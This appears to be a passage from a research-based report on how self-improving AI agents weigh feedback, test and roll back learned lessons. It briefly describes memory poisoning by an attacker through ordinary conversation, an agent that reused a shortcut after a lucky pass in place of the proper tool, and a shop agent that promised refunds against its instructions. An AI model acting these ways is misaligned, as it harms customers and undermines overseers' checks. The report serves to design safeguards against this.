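Collecting more acceptances reduces the effect of random errors but not systematic ones. In the earlier example, users kept 95% of correct outputs and 60% of wrong ones, so each acceptance multiplies the odds that the work is correct by 0.95/0.60, or 1.58. Ten independent acceptances would multiply the odds by almost 100. But if a rule causes a fault that users never notice, they will accept the work every time, and even ten acceptances will provide no evidence that the work is correct. The default for acceptance rests mostly on this arithmetic, not on an experiment comparing ways to use acceptances.

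Failed tests can block a release by default, because wrongly blocking a patch usually just delays it, while a wrongly released patch reaches customers. This rule rests on a judgement about which mistake is worse, and it requires that an engineer can fix or remove a bad test. The default also treats a pass as evidence only of what the tests check, and experiments in the studies of coding benchmarks strongly support this.

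A pass can also mislead a system about which method to reuse. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that browse websites and save lessons after each task. When a map website didn't load properly, one agent estimated the distance between two places with the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance over the Earth's surface. The estimate was occasionally close enough to count as correct. The agent saved the method and used it on later tasks instead of the website's route planner. The earlier it saved the method, the more often it used it.

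The default for delayed outcomes is largely a judgement. Suspending a lesson is easy to reverse, so a system can do it before anyone knows whether the lesson caused the problem. *When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides a little experimental support. Its agents stop using a stored lesson once it has misfired too often. Without this monitoring, their success rate fell from 39.8% to 39.0% on web tasks and from 78.8% to 77.2% on tasks in simulated apps. However, a misfire in a benchmark is much easier to trace to a lesson than a customer complaint that arrives six weeks later.

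The evidence on self-critique is better. Luo and colleagues found that agents' objections to their first solutions were nearly always right, while their approvals were right only about half the time. When Tang and colleagues let a language model decide which lessons to keep, instead of testing the agent on sample cases, success fell by 3.1 percentage points on web tasks and 4.7 points on app tasks.

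### Combining the evidence on one patch

Suppose that 70% of an assistant's patches are good, and that a new one has passed the tests and the user has accepted it. To combine this evidence, a developer can use likelihood ratios. The likelihood ratio of an approval is the rate at which the signal approves good work divided by the rate at which it approves bad work. If the signals' errors are independent once the true quality is fixed, then

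$$\frac{P(\text{good} \mid \text{approvals})}{P(\text{bad} \mid \text{approvals})} = \frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})} \times \text{LR}_1 \times \text{LR}_2 \times \cdots$$

The starting odds are 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. Acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 1.58, as above. The test suite from the first example passes 90% of good patches and 30% of bad ones, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 3.

Now suppose the assistant also reviews its patch and approves it. This approval adds little evidence, because the faults that remain after the tests and the user's inspection are mostly ones that the assistant also finds hard to see. If its review approves 95% of the remaining good patches and 86% of the remaining bad ones, the ratio is only 1.1. A developer who assumed that the review was as informative as the tests and independent of them would use a ratio of 3 instead.

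| Evidence counted | Odds that the patch is good | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 | 70% |
| Acceptance | 3.7 | 79% |
| Acceptance and tests | 11.1 | 92% |
| The same, with self-critique counted as 3 | 33.2 | 97% |
| The same, with self-critique counted as 1.1 | 12.2 | 92% |

The difference between 97% and 92% means that the developer who assumed independence would expect 3 bad patches in every 100 and get about 8.

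Acceptance and tests may not be independent either. A user who sees that a patch passed its tests has less reason to read it. In the extreme case, the user accepts everything that passes, so acceptance adds no information and the probability that the patch is good is 87.5%. If users who have seen the tests pass accept 98% of good patches and 85% of bad ones, the ratio for acceptance is 1.15 and the probability is 89%. A developer who wants independent judgements could ask some users to review a patch before showing them the test results.

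The result also depends on how often the assistant's patches are good before any feedback is considered. On a type of task where only 40% are good, the same acceptance and passing tests raise the probability that a patch is good to 76%.

None of these figures is the probability that a lesson drawn from the patch is true. The haversine estimate was sometimes correct, but agents drew a bad lesson from it.

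### When the signals disagree

When the tests pass but the user objects, the patch in the example is about as likely to be good as bad. Users in the example reject 5% of good work and 40% of bad work, so a rejection multiplies the odds that the patch is good by 0.05/0.40, or 0.125. With passing tests, the odds are 2.33 × 3 × 0.125 = 0.875, or a probability of 47%.

The user's comments are more useful than this figure. If they object to something the tests don't cover, the objection doesn't conflict with the tests, and the assistant should make the change for that user and add a test if the task requires it. If the user says a date is wrong but the date passes a test, someone has to check the invoice to find out whether the user or the test is wrong. The assistant shouldn't answer the objection by pointing to the passing tests, because the tests may be wrong.

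In the invoice case, a colleague accepted the patch and a customer later found wrong dates. Once someone reproduces the fault, the colleague's acceptance no longer counts as evidence that the patch was good. The developer should then look for other patches that take dates from UTC, suspend any lessons the assistant saved from the faulty patch, and add a test for an invoice issued just after midnight. The developer has also learned that reviewers at this company tend to miss time zone errors, so their acceptance of date changes should count for less.

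A bad outcome can have causes other than the assistant's work. Microsoft's November 2026 guide to Foundry, its platform for building AI agents, advises teams to rule these out before they adjust an agent whose scores have fallen. A tool may have stopped working, customers may have started asking for new things, or someone may have changed the grader.

How an assistant should handle conflicting corrections from two users depends on whether the corrections affect shared work. If one user wants dates written with the day first and another wants the month first, the assistant can save both preferences and use each with the person who gave it. It can't follow both in a file they share, so the person responsible for the project has to choose. If the assistant followed the most recent request instead, the two users could keep overruling each other, possibly without knowing it.

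GitHub avoids some of these conflicts by keeping personal preferences out of Copilot's code reviews, which use only facts about the repository. If two users disagree about a fact, such as which time zone the accounting system uses, checking the system's settings matters more than counting the people on each side. Until someone checks, the assistant should leave the shared default unchanged and tell both users that the question is unsettled.

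The last disagreement is between self-critique and all the other feedback. The weak critic above rejects 5% of good patches and 14% of bad ones, so its objection multiplies the odds that the patch is good by 0.05/0.14, or 0.36. This lowers the probability from 92% to 80%. The critic's objections are far more informative than its approvals, which barely changed the probability.

But four out of five of these objections would still be false alarms, so an assistant that rewrote its patch after each one would mostly be changing good work. It should test the objection first. If the objection is "This code uses UTC, and the company is in Berlin", the assistant can export an invoice issued at half past midnight and check its date, which takes a minute. If the objection is only that the patch "could be more robust", the assistant has nothing to test and can go ahead with the patch.

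### Testing a lesson before keeping it

Many systems that learn from experience save lessons without testing them. According to *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026), two well-known methods, ACE and A-MEM, add new instructions or notes without separately testing whether these additions improve performance.

Experiments by Ye and colleagues suggest that this is risky even when the feedback is accurate. The researchers told the model that wrote the lessons whether each task had really succeeded. With the benchmark's usual task order, which starts with easier tasks, a method called ReasoningBank raised the success rate by a statistically insignificant 1.5 percentage points. When the researchers shuffled the tasks, the success rate fell to 4.5 points below that of an agent with no memory.

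Some of the lessons were plausible but useless, such as agents' repeated advice to themselves to use programming interfaces when they could only use a web browser. Giving the lesson writer the grading criteria, error messages and clearer instructions recovered 31% of the loss. Even when the verdict on a task is correct, the lesson can be wrong, because the model still has to work out why the task succeeded or failed. Ye and colleagues therefore call unvalidated memories "merely unverified hypotheses."

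Tang and colleagues treat lessons as hypotheses in practice. Their system writes each lesson with a condition for when it applies, the change in behaviour it calls for, the expected effect and a way to check that effect. It then adds the lesson temporarily and runs three kinds of test:

- 8 cases where the lesson should help
- 16 cases that look similar but where the lesson may not apply
- 16 old cases that the agent already handles correctly

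The system keeps the lesson only if it helps enough on the first group and does almost no harm on the other two. If the harm occurs only in a recognisable type of case, the system can narrow the lesson's condition once and retest the lesson.

In one run, the system kept 104 of 380 proposed lessons. It rejected another 101 that had helped enough on the cases they were meant for but failed on 22.8% of the similar-looking cases, compared with 1.3% for the lessons it kept. A system that tested lessons only on the cases they were meant for would have kept about as many risky lessons as good ones. When the researchers removed the similar-looking cases, the share of kept lessons that proved harmful rose from 3.6% to 10.6%.

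These are the best results available on testing lessons before keeping them, but they come from benchmarks with good automatic checkers. An invoice system with three tests can't reproduce these results. Sixteen cases are also too few to rule out moderate harm, because a lesson that fails on 10% of similar-looking cases has a 19% chance of passing all 16.

*Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern for robots that revise their own written instructions. When the system kept only changes that did better in a side-by-side test, the improvements held on sequences of skills the robots hadn't practised. A simpler version that kept every new set of lessons began to write rules for particular training tasks and lost its gains. The simpler version also lacked several other features, so testing may not explain the whole difference.

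Developers should approve a change using different cases from those they used to develop it. Suppose a developer tries ten new sets of instructions, all exactly as good as the old ones, on 100 tasks that the assistant completes 70% of the time. If the results vary independently, the best of the ten will score about 77% by luck alone. Microsoft's instructions for Foundry's optimiser describe ranking candidates on the same dataset used to measure the original agent, so the winning score is probably somewhat inflated.

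The full Foundry process corrects for this. As Microsoft describes it, an automated workflow samples records of recent work, and people review the labels on them. The optimiser then proposes changes to the agent's instructions, tools or model. Before the selected change reaches customers, an engineer reviews it and it has to pass tests that the optimiser hasn't used. InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents* (2026) reports that the optimiser is still in preview.

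A related Foundry feature writes lessons directly from records of an agent's work. *Learning agent skills from production traces*, by Komma, Kim and colleagues, describes a shop's agent that promised a customer a full $33 refund, although its instructions required a $5 fee. No error appeared in the logs, and the agent had made the same mistake with other customers that week. The feature finds such patterns and writes an instruction to prevent them.

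On Microsoft's own benchmarks, the new instructions raised scores by an average of 9.2 points. The feature can also generate its own criteria if the team hasn't set up an evaluation. These criteria pointed in the right direction in 31 of 35 runs, which is encouraging but not fully reliable. A developer always decides whether to use the new instructions.

If there is no test set, a system can introduce a lesson in stages. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) proposes trying it first on old cases, then in "shadow mode", where the system records what it would have done on new tasks without acting on it, and only then letting it affect real work. For invoices, the assistant could produce each file with and without the lesson for a month and show a person the files that differ.

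### Sources, expiry and undoing a lesson

Reviewing a lesson later requires a record of where it came from. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends storing with each memory when the system created it, what evidence supported it, whether that evidence is still valid and whether something newer has replaced it. To apply the defaults above, the system also needs to record who gave the feedback and which users and tasks it covers.

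Storing the original evidence is more useful than storing only a single confidence score. *Closing the Feedback Loop* (2026) points out that when such a score drops, the system can't reconstruct why. GitHub stores facts about a repository with references to the supporting code, and preferences with references that can include the user's own words. In the feature that Komma and colleagues describe, every lesson has to quote the record it came from, and the system discards any quotation it can't find in that record.

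The source also determines what feedback may change. Copilot saves facts about a repository only in response to actions by people with permission to change its code, and saves a user's preferences only from that user's own interactions. For a product used by the public, a sensible rule is that anyone can report a fault, but a report only starts an investigation. Otherwise an attacker could use an ordinary conversation to plant a false rule that later affects other people. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) adds that the system being changed must not control the tests or thresholds for accepting the change. These rules are judgements borrowed from ordinary security practice.

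Lessons also go out of date, so Copilot checks repository facts against the current code. GitHub (2026) tested this by planting false facts in repositories, and reports that the agents consistently noticed and corrected the contradictions. These were easy cases, because the planted facts contradicted the code and referred to irrelevant or nonexistent parts of it.

Copilot's 28-day limit on unused entries is a judgement, since GitHub hasn't published a comparison of different limits. A fixed limit suits facts that come up every week, but it would delete a rule about the year-end accounts long before anyone needed it again. Reviewing a lesson when the code or policy behind it changes avoids this problem, as long as the record identifies that code or policy.

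Undoing a lesson is the least developed part of these systems. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) classified 435 works related to agents with lasting memory. Of these, 200 dealt with writing to memory, 87 with validating what was written, 66 with forgetting and only 27 with rollback.

Deleting a note may not remove its influence, because the system may have copied its content into summaries or other notes. Asking an agent to forget a note may not even delete it. According to Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code*, such a request only downvotes a memory stored online, and the user has to delete it permanently in GitHub's settings.

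One way to undo a bad lesson is to save versions of the whole memory and return to an earlier one. *ChronoMem* (2026) describes a system that lets users ask for this in ordinary language. Returning to an earlier version also discards every good lesson saved since then, so it works best soon after the mistake. Removing one lesson and everything derived from it is more precise, but it requires records of what the system derived from each lesson. If the system learns through weight updates, a developer usually has to return to an earlier model and repeat the later training without the bad data.

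None of this fixes invoices that customers have already received. To find and correct the affected ones, the company needs a record of which lessons influenced which actions.

### What caution costs

Every lesson that a system delays or rejects may be a true one, and users then have to repeat their corrections. Suppose a share $p$ of proposed lessons are true. Each use of a true lesson gains $b$ and each use of a false one loses $c$. A test lets through a share $g$ of the true lessons and $f$ of the false ones. Ignoring the cost of running it, the test is worthwhile if

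$$(1-p)(1-f)\,c > p\,(1-g)\,b.$$

The left side is the harm avoided by stopping false lessons, and the right side is the benefit lost by stopping true ones.

If 80% of lessons are true, and the test passes 70% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones, the test is worth using when a false lesson does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a true one does good. That is likely for a rule that affects every customer's invoices. But when a user states a preference about their own files, perhaps 95% of the resulting lessons are true. The same test would then be worth using only if the harm were more than 7 times the good, which is unlikely for a date format that the user can change back in seconds. This is the main reason to save personal corrections at once and test shared rules first.

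Komma and colleagues write that "a wrong lesson does more harm than a missing one." The formula shows that this is often true, but it depends on how many lessons are wrong and how well the test identifies them.

In the experiments by Tang and colleagues, caution improved performance. Removing the similar-looking cases from the tests let more lessons through, but success on web tasks fell from 39.8% to 37.4%. The main drawback was the amount of computing required. Running all 40 cases with and without a lesson takes up to 80 attempts, and the system can propose three lessons after each task. A small company is unlikely to run that many attempts for every correction, though it could for a rule that affects all its customers.

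Checking lessons when they are used takes less work than keeping them all up to date. GitHub chose this for Copilot because a few quick looks at the code can confirm a fact, while maintaining the whole store of memories would be complex and expensive. In GitHub's A/B test, developers merged 90% of the coding agent's pull requests when it had memory and 83% when it didn't, though merged work isn't necessarily correct.

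A strict test can also reject changes whose benefits come later. Zhou and colleagues describe an agent whose searches for papers keep failing. It changes its logging code to record the details of each request, and finds from the new logs that it has been writing dates in a format the search tool doesn't accept. The logging change didn't fix any searches by itself, so a system that keeps only changes that raise the score would have rejected it, and the agent might never have found the fault. A developer could make an exception for changes that only collect more information, as long as they don't make anything worse.
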